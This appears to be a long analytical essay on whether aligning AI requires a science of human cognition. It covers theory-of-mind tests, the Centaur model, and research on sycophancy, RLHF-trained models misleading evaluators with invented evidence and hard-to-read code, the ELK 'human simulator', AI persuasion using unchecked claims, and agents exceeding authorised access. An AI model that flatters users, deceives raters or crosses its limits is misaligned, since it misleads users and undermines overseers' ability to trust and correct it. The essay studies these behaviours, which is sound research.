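Doering and colleagues gave their system a simple theory of mind, in which people choose what they want from what they believe is available. Llama-3-70B's developers did not build in such a theory. They trained the model to predict text and follow instructions, and researchers later discovered that it had acquired a way to keep track of what characters know.

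Psychology contributed more to the tests. The false-belief task comes from developmental psychology, and *CoSToM* (2026) looks for the layers of a language model that hold information about a speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. To choose situations for their stories, Gu and colleagues drew on research about secrecy and deception, and on the economist George Akerlof's work on second-hand goods with hidden defects. Without this research, they might have written more stories in which one person moves an object while another is out of the room.

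Much of the remaining work required only everyday knowledge of people. Gu and colleagues used language models to generate 3,600 stories, had three crowdworkers check each one, and kept the 1,147 stories in which all three approved every part. To judge the story about Mary, a checker had to know that shoppers can't see inside a closed can. It also takes no special training to see that Bob doesn't know what Carla put in her cup.

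Prakash and colleagues explain the model's answers with almost no psychology. They needed the idea of belief to write the questions and decide which answers were correct, but the markers and lookbacks they found resemble how a computer program stores the location of data and later uses that location to retrieve the data. They present this as a mechanism in language models and don't claim that people think the same way.

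Methods from psychology can also mislead researchers who apply them to machines. When a child passes a false-belief test by saying where Sally will look for her marble, psychologists can usually assume that the child will also act on that understanding. Riemer and colleagues argue, from research on language models, that nobody should assume the same of these models. Correct answers to the test may therefore be weaker evidence about a machine than about a child.

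These results count against the premise that a system can have a model of people's beliefs only if researchers first have a science of belief. As with Horter and colleagues' judge, the training text probably included some psychology, which may have helped the models with stories that resemble the published tests. But most of the people who wrote that text had no scientific theory of belief.

Developers still have to find out whether a model that can say what people know will also use that information. If they had only asked GPT-5 what people know, they could easily have missed that it was much worse at predicting what those people would do.

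## Models that predict human choices, and whether they amount to understanding

Researchers have also trained a language model, Centaur, to predict what people do. If it predicts people well because it has captured how they think, it comes close to meeting both needs, since a machine would contain a model of people's minds and scientists could study that model to learn about people. Its critics doubt that it has captured how people think.

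### Ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) introduced Centaur, a model built from Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model that kept track of Carla's coffee. The researchers collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as plain text to make a dataset called Psych-101. In one session, a participant picked slot machine C and lost eight points, then picked B and got nothing. In other experiments, people chose between lotteries, remembered letters or picked the odd one out of three objects.

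They then *fine-tuned* Llama, meaning they continued its training on this new material. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. Only predictions of the participants' responses counted in training, so the model learned to predict what people chose, not how experimenters word their instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

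The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, the score is

−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the option the person took. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with theories that psychologists had developed for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised theory |
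|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised theories in all but one of the familiar experiments. The last three rows come from experiments outside the training data, one of which replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. The researchers had fitted the specialised theory for the three-option task to a task with two options, so it did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

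The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur. Each specialised theory had one set of parameters for everybody, so it couldn't adjust to someone who learns unusually slowly. Centaur could, because its input included everything the participant had done so far. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later, the researchers also had Centaur predict each choice without the participant's other choices as input. It then did only about as well as the specialised theories, so in those two experiments, at least, its lead came from having that extra information.

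Learning someone's habits is useful, and it would help a calendar assistant too, but it doesn't require understanding the task.

### Shortcuts

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted people's choices much better than the specialised theories did. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, thought it might have worked out the task from the remaining text, so they went further. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens. They decide whether to plant each tree and then find out how many points it was worth. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

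- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of choices, so that no trees or points remained.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text contained.

After the first and third changes, Centaur still beat the specialised theories on all four tasks. With only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice. But Centaur did significantly worse after every change than with the full text, so it had made some use of what they removed.

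The version with only the choices is the best evidence for their conclusion. Nobody can tell from a string of letters which trees grow where, so Centaur must have used something other than an understanding of the task. The order to choose J is a weaker test, because the participants never received it. Someone who reads this order and sees that the participant chose the other option half the time should conclude that the participant is ignoring it, so a good predictor would also fail this test. Deleting the instructions is a fairly weak test too, since the points reveal which trees to plant.

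In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof. He didn't think they had refuted the wider project, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text. Centaur's creators hadn't answered Live Science's questions by publication.

The closest thing to a reply comes from a later study by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they tested Centaur on newer experiments that it hadn't trained on, and found that fine-tuning had improved its predictions there too. This makes it less likely that Centaur had simply memorised the patterns of the 160 experiments it trained on. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, because assuming that people repeat their earlier choices would also help to predict them in new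 experiments.

### Where Centaur and people differ

Soon after Centaur appeared, Science (2025) reported that cognitive scientists had objected that it could recall far more digits and react faster than people can. People who hear a string of digits can usually repeat about seven. A language model still has the whole string in its input, so it can easily copy a much longer one.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue more generally that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thinking and therefore behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give the model absurd instructions. They also consider the original tests too easy, because it remains unclear whether Centaur reproduces many of the effects psychologists use to decide between theories.

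These failures would matter to developers who wanted to use a model like Centaur in place of human raters. Suppose they want to know whether a tired rater would notice a mistake on the fortieth page of an AI agent's log. A model with all forty pages in its input may predict that she would notice it.

To stand in for people, a model also has to generate behaviour from scratch. When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, it is given her real choices up to that point, so it may predict each next choice well without being able to simulate a whole experiment. Binz and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which Centaur received its own earlier choices instead of a person's. On a task with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Musslick, Namazova and colleagues (2025) evaluated prediction and generation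 separately in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They don't think Centaur can yet do for psychology what AlphaFold did for the study of proteins.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that a theory of the mind should rule out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall over time. But someone could invent data with either pattern and train a network like Centaur to predict it. They conclude that Centaur leads towards a "model of behavior *sans* cognition".

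Centaur has learned something specific to people. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. Orr and colleagues object to the method, which might have worked just as well on the artificial agent if the researchers had trained on the agent's choices. Centaur is human-like because of its training data, and researchers still have to find out why people behave as they do.

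### Two explanations of the same choices

Binz and colleagues say that a model that predicts behaviour is a first step towards a theory of cognition, and they tried to show a possible next step with an experiment in which people choose between two products. Four experts have each rated both products as good or bad, and the experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to explain the participants' choices. One suggestion was that people count the good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule predicted the choices better than the three theories from the original study, but not as well as Centaur. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 (lower is better).

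The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the formula. In all of them, people had picked the product that had fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two shortcuts, counting good ratings and following the best expert. The new formula scored 71.7 and is short enough to read. The researchers concluded that people combine shortcuts rather than weigh all the ratings.

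The new formula can't establish that. Counting gives every good rating one point. The researchers' version of following the best expert gives the four experts' ratings 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points. An equal blend of the two gives 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which is another way to weigh all the ratings. Suppose Tom blends the two shortcuts this way, while Ana weighs each expert by how reliable he is and arrives at the same four weights. Tom and Ana will have the same preference between any two products, so no number of choices in this experiment could tell them apart. The theory of weighing that the researchers rejected used fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which differ from Ana's.

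In a changed version of the task, the experts are right 90%, 89%, 88% and 87% of the time. The first two experts like one product and the last two like the other. Tom uses only the ranking of the experts, which hasn't changed, so he still gives the first product 1.75 points and the second about 1.19. Ana sees four experts who are almost equally good and hardly cares which product she gets.

If we could explain the original choices, we would know whether people use the experts' ranking or their reliability, and so which of these to expect. A formula that only fits those choices doesn't show which they use. Centaur would make a prediction about the new task based on what it learned from other experiments, and it might well be right, but researchers would have to test people to find out.

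The same difference could matter for human oversight. Suppose the four experts are automated checkers whose verdicts help a rater compare two AI-written answers. If developers improve the weaker checkers, Ana will rely on them more, but Tom won't. Developers who know only how raters chose before the improvement can't tell whether a rater will respond like Ana or like Tom, though they could run a new test after each change.

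Evidence from inside Centaur doesn't settle the matter either. Binz and colleagues found that its internal activity matched human brain activity more closely after fine-tuning, although nobody had trained it to do this. Orr and colleagues consider the match speculative, and point out that nobody has explained how Centaur's parts would map onto those of a brain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms.

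### Assistants predict people less well

In a 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested how well language models predict people's responses, using Psych-201, a dataset they compiled of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. This further training is called *post-training*, and it often includes RLHF. In three families of models, the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. This suggests that most researchers who use language models in place of human participants are making a mistake by using chat assistants, which they choose because they are easy to get and instruct.

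The differences were small. The study measures them by Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two sets of scores by how much the scores vary. By convention, even 0.2 counts as small, and the average was 0.14 for models trained to reason, 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions and 0.07 for those trained on images. But for instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Further training can also help, as with Centaur, whose predictions on new experiments improved by 0.28 after fine-tuning on human choices.

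Binz and colleagues suspect that base models absorb people's mental shortcuts from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. On the Linda problem, for example, a model trained to be right may give a low probability to the answer that most people choose. Post-trained models may also be too sure of their answers, given how erratic people are, but that alone shouldn't make them worse than base models at picking the most likely response, and they were worse.

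This result seems to count against the hope that alignment training will give AI systems better models of people, but the test was narrow. The models only had to continue a transcript of an experiment, not describe the mistakes people tend to make. A doctor can know that a patient believes antibiotics cure colds without sharing that belief. Similarly, a model could get worse at continuing transcripts and still predict its users' errors.

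The researchers also gave the models information about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference to the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in experiments on development, where age does affect behaviour. Holmov and colleagues found that language models represent facts of this kind about their users, but these small effects suggest that such facts may do little to help an assistant predict what a given user will do.

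### Letting AI systems do the psychology

In the experiment with the four experts, an AI system suggested a theory and people improved it. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a system that automates more of the work. Its AI agents, which run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, build theories from fifty experiments in which Centaur simulates the participants. Each experiment has 25 simulated participants, who each make about 96 choices between pairs of options. The whole process used roughly 24 hours of computing time on a graphics processor.

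The theories are precise enough to run as simulations, so the researchers tested each one by simulating 200 participants and comparing their choices with those of real people in ten experiments they had held back. They ran the same test on theories from a version of the process that used human participants. The main finding, stated in the paper's full title, is that theories from simulated data "can generalize to humans".

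Without the ten human experiments, the agents might have produced a theory of Centaur rather than of people. If most people choose as Tom does but Centaur chooses as Ana does, the agents could design the right experiment to tell Tom from Ana, run it on Centaur and get the wrong answer. Only real participants could reveal the mistake, and even ten experiments might not be enough if none of them changed the feature of the task that Tom and Ana respond to differently.

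The process also depends on earlier research on people. Centaur could stand in for participants only because it had learned from more than ten million human choices, which psychologists had collected over many years. The agents add a way to turn some of what Centaur learned into theories people can read.

Other researchers are trying to automate the study of *psychological representations*, the ways people organise what they know, such as which sounds they treat as similar. Princeton University (2026) lists a talk on this, *Automated Discovery of Psychological Representations using Language Model Agents*, at the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. This work could matter to people who, like Rane and colleagues, argue that humans and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values.

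### What automated research does to the word "first"

Automated psychology partly reverses the order that the science claim requires, because existing AI systems produce the theories. Someone who relies on capable AI to produce the science can't also require the science to be complete before anyone builds capable AI. In any case, developers haven't waited. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* reports that cognitive science has had only a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced systems.

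A defender of the science claim could still argue that the science is needed by some later point, for instance before people give AI systems work that nobody can check. Under this view, which is close to the weak version of the claim, researchers would use today's systems to study people and use the results to supervise the next systems.

If AI agents can do years of psychology research in a few weeks, the complete theory that the strong version requires might arrive much sooner. But faster research would not change whether alignment needs such a theory. So far, the faster methods have dealt with simple tasks, such as choosing between two options. Studying how experts judge a long research plan still requires the experts' time.

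Using AI in this research also creates a problem of trust. If an AI system supplies the knowledge of raters' errors that the middle version calls for, its faults may affect how well people supervise other systems, even if it isn't deceptive. For example, if agents tested their theories on an ordinary chat assistant instead of Centaur, the assistant might answer more correctly than people do, and developers might then give raters tasks that are too hard for them. A misaligned system could deliberately leave out the errors it meant to exploit. Researchers can guard against both problems by testing the theories on new human participants. They can't test a theory of what people value in the same way, because even perfect predictions of people's choices wouldn't establish what they value.

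It is also unclear whether research by AI systems would give human researchers the understanding that the science claim requires. The formula with the four experts fits on one line, so anyone can see that it describes Ana as well as Tom. A theory of ten thousand lines of code might predict people better but be as hard to understand as Centaur. Developers might still be able to use it to correct raters' biases without anyone gaining a scientific understanding of those biases.

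## What deployed systems show about modelling people

Suppose the calendar assistant deletes the client meeting, and the woman, who still thinks the meeting is off, gives it a thumbs-up. The assistant may have failed to detect her mistake. It may have represented the mistake and deleted the meeting anyway, because training had rewarded it for pleasing users. Or it may have had no model of her at all, and had only learned to do whatever earns a thumbs-up. A better model of people would fix the problem only in the first case. Released systems and trials with real people provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

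### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants for *sycophancy*, the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

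One test helps separate sycophancy from ignorance. The researchers chose 15 famous poems and checked that each assistant could name the poets. They then asked the assistants to analyse each poem but named the wrong poet, for example attributing John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it. They had the right information, but the test doesn't show whether they also represented the user as mistaken. They may have just followed the wording of the request.

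Sharma and colleagues suspected that human raters had taught the assistants to agree with users. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in terms of 23 features, and used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Under the usual RLHF formula, an answer with a 56% chance of being preferred has a reward score only about a quarter of a point higher than the other answer's. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

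OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process.

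Nothing in this account suggests that the new version understood its users any worse than the old one. The company misunderstood those users when it took their approval in the moment as evidence that the update was good for them. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. This supports the middle version of the science claim, since developers have to know what a thumbs-up measures. But OpenAI didn't need a new discovery about people to avoid the mistake. Sharma and colleagues had published their study eighteen months earlier, and OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk.

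### Sycophancy in 2026

Agreeing with a user is often right, so a test that counts every agreement as a fault will exaggerate how often models err. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only *inappropriate agreement*, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed for invented users, with and without information about the user.

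The models agreed inappropriately 7.0 percentage points more often on average when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. So a more accurate picture of the user made the models less likely to correct her, as we would expect if they were using knowledge of people to please them.

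Another possible explanation is that the model makes a bad inference: it may treat a user's mistaken claim as more credible because her profile says she works in that field. The study also used artificial users, and companies have since released newer models. Still, without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so at least some developers seem able to avoid nearly all of it on a test like this one.

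Bhattacharjee and colleagues also re-examined human preferences, partly in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The difference was often largest when the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from human raters, although the researchers didn't train a model on these preferences to see what it would learn.

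The researchers found another possible source of sycophancy in the automated judges that now do much of the rating. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for twenty values they had selected as likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria and on its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with their opposites, and it was higher with the original criteria for all twenty values. Here the trouble began with a poor description of support, since a supportive friend can still point out a mistake.

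A mistaken view of people may also explain why models back down when questioned. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4 to 11% of cases. The paper suggests that training has led models to treat the question as a sign that the first answer was wrong. People also ask it out of curiosity or for reassurance, and a model that took this into account would have less reason to change its answer. However, the researchers couldn't look inside the models, and a tendency to please users would alone produce much the same behaviour.

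### Training that misleads raters

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes this more likely. They used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program, with bonuses for correct judgements. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was built from general preferences in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and the other from people's judgements on the task itself.

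| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Rise in wrong outputs accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Questions, judgements on the task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 |

The models barely improved at either task. They got better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In the formal work on human belief models, this is called deceptive inflation.

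The programming result suggests that a system can learn to mislead people without having a model of them. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. The reward included nothing about people or their beliefs, but it missed the same kinds of errors that the evaluators did. To earn it, the model only had to learn which programs pass two easy tests.

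Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that could detect almost perfectly when another model, deliberately trained to write flawed programs, was writing them. On their own models, the probe did no better than chance. This is a problem for the earlier objection to Cvitkovic's argument, that researchers could validate a deception detector on models they had trained to deceive. Such a detector may miss misleading behaviour that nobody intended.

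Wen and colleagues' evaluators would probably have caught more mistakes with more time, and no direct replication of the study on newer models appears to have been published. In a 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, raters missed more of an AI model's errors when they had its help. But the model had not been trained on those raters' approval, so the result doesn't show whether RLHF still has the effect that Wen and colleagues found.

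### The human simulator

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained in 2021 why this kind of training might go wrong even with a very capable system. Their report is about *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to tell people what it knows. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked this out, so its developers train a *reporter*, an extra component that answers questions about what is going on.

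Christiano, Cotra and Xu contrast two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* reports what the AI knows about the diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and reports that instead. As long as people judge the training examples correctly, both reporters give the same answers. When the thief holds up the picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

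Mistakes in the training examples make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and the camera fools them in 20. The direct translator will match 980 of the labels and the human simulator will match all 1,000, so training will favour the human simulator. If the developers remove the 20 bad examples, the two reporters will tie, and something other than the labels will determine which one training produces.

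The human simulator has the model of people's beliefs that the machine claim requires, and it can mislead people because of that model, as the con artist can. So improving a system's model of people could produce a more convincing human simulator. Lang and Forré would instead use the same kind of knowledge to correct for what evaluators fail to see.

Better research on human judgement could help developers find more of the bad examples. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered giving labellers more help, but objected that the reporter might then simulate the better-informed labellers and still give the wrong answer wherever they were fooled. However, Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a method that would work in the worst case. A developer who only needs to catch more mistakes than last year could gain a lot from better-informed labellers.

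### Persuasion without a theory of persuasion

Persuading people seems to require understanding them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

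The AI models changed people's ratings by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. They beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

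When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The researchers did give the AI models a strategy for changing opinions. They told them to provide a lot of information, because this had worked best in earlier trials. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had compared eight prompts, several based on theories of persuasion. Telling the models to be as persuasive as possible, without giving them a strategy, changed opinions by 8.3 points, while telling them to give information changed opinions by 10.6. Two strategies from psychology did worse than the plain instruction: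 appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on long personal conversations.

So the developers didn't have to supply a theory of persuasion for the models to be persuasive. Psychology suggested strategies to try, including the one that worked best, but the researchers needed trials to find out which helped. They also made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive by training a second model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, then choosing that reply. The second model learned this from about 56,000 conversations, without a stated theory of why people change their minds.

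Knowing the individual mattered little in the 2025 trials, where information such as a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it added less than half a point on average. In 2026, the researchers limited some AI models to messages about as long as the debaters' and made them reply about as slowly. These models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Without the limits, the AI wrote messages more than five times as long as the debaters' and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits.

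Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A system can therefore change what many people believe, and leave some of them with false beliefs, without a detailed model of any of them. These experiments can't rule out that it relies on a general picture of people it learned in training.

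### Knowing what people want and acting on it

In 2013, Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of AI, argued that a system can know what people want without caring about it, meaning that the knowledge doesn't guide its choice of actions in their favour. He was responding to people who thought that a sufficiently intelligent system would be safe because it would understand what its makers had meant. He also worried that if developers set a system's goals before it can understand what they mean, it may later understand them perfectly and keep pursuing the goals it already has.

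Language models learn a great deal about people from text before their developers train them to be assistants, so the developers can build on what the models have already learned. That is a reason for hope, but the later training may still reward the wrong thing. For example, it can teach a model to give flattering answers even if the model can distinguish them from helpful ones.

In 2026, AI companies reported several cases of agents going beyond what they were authorised to do, such as by reaching computer systems that weren't part of a test. Such a report doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood its limits or disregarded them. An agent that mistook an outside system for part of the test would need to understand its instructions better. But if it recognised the limit and crossed it because that helped it finish the task, better knowledge of what people want might make no difference.

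Investigators could ask the agent, in a separate conversation, whether the action was allowed. If it says no, it presumably knew the rule. But the models that Gu and colleagues tested often failed to use information they could state, and an agent might likewise know a rule and fail to apply it. Attempts to hide the action would be stronger evidence of disregard, because they suggest that the agent expected an objection.

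### Goals that people haven't formed yet

Sometimes an assistant fails because the person doesn't yet know what she wants. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) compare assistants that treat a vague first request as a complete set of instructions to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants the broom to do his chores and falls asleep, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Similarly, someone might ask an assistant for an essay before deciding what to argue, and get a polished one. Someone else might ask how to be more productive and get a list of tips, when his real problem is burnout he hasn't recognised.

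Jo and colleagues describe three things that can go wrong. The assistant may carry out a task before the user has worked out her goal. The first draft may have too much influence on everything she thinks of afterwards. Or she may be pleased at the time and regret it later. They propose measuring this last problem as

max(s_now − s_later, 0)

where s is her satisfaction. If she gives the essay 9 out of 10 today and 5 a month later, the result is 4. A thumbs-up only records the 9.

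The usual remedy is to have the assistant ask questions. Jo and colleagues suggest choosing between asking and answering so as to minimise

E[M] + λC

where E[M] is the expected harm from a wrong response, C is the cost of asking for more information and λ is how much weight the developers give to that cost. In the calendar example, suppose there is a 20% chance that deleting the meeting would be a mistake, and that the mistake would cost the woman 50 points. The expected harm is 10, so a question that removes the risk is worth asking if it costs her less than 10 points of patience. With the essay, it is much harder to put a number on M, since the writer has no settled goal yet for a draft to miss.

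This is a failure to understand people, but modelling the user's present beliefs and wishes wouldn't be enough to fix it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while choosing. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. An assistant's questions can therefore shape a user's preferences as well as reveal them. The assistant needs to know how people usually get from a rough idea to a definite goal, and which decisions to leave to them.

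Jo and colleagues think that a language model could work out the stages of a task as it goes along, or that developers could build in what experts know about common tasks such as writing. Neither approach would require a finished science of how people form goals. Their paper is a proposal, and it uses examples as evidence about existing methods. One assistant trained to collaborate still tended to write finished drafts too early, and another trained to ask questions often asked generic ones. Many users might prefer a quick draft, and Jo and colleagues accept that slowing them down for their own good can be paternalistic.

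### Where research on people helped

Behavioural science has been most useful for finding problems with human ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, start from decades of research showing that people will answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion. They looked for signs of this in two sets of ratings and found inconsistencies that weren't random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This large change doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. A rater may be inconsistent because a question is hard, and removing them would remove a useful sign of doubt.

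How developers collect ratings seems to matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at cases where a user made an unjustified moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study differences in values, they preferred it 2.3 points less often. Asking different people, or giving them a different role, might therefore reduce sycophancy, but the two datasets also contain different conversations, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

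The fixes so far have depended less on psychology. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. Wen and colleagues watched their evaluators work and learned how they checked programs, but didn't find a way to stop a model from exploiting those methods. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters on how the AI had beaten them, the debaters made about 50% more claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive.
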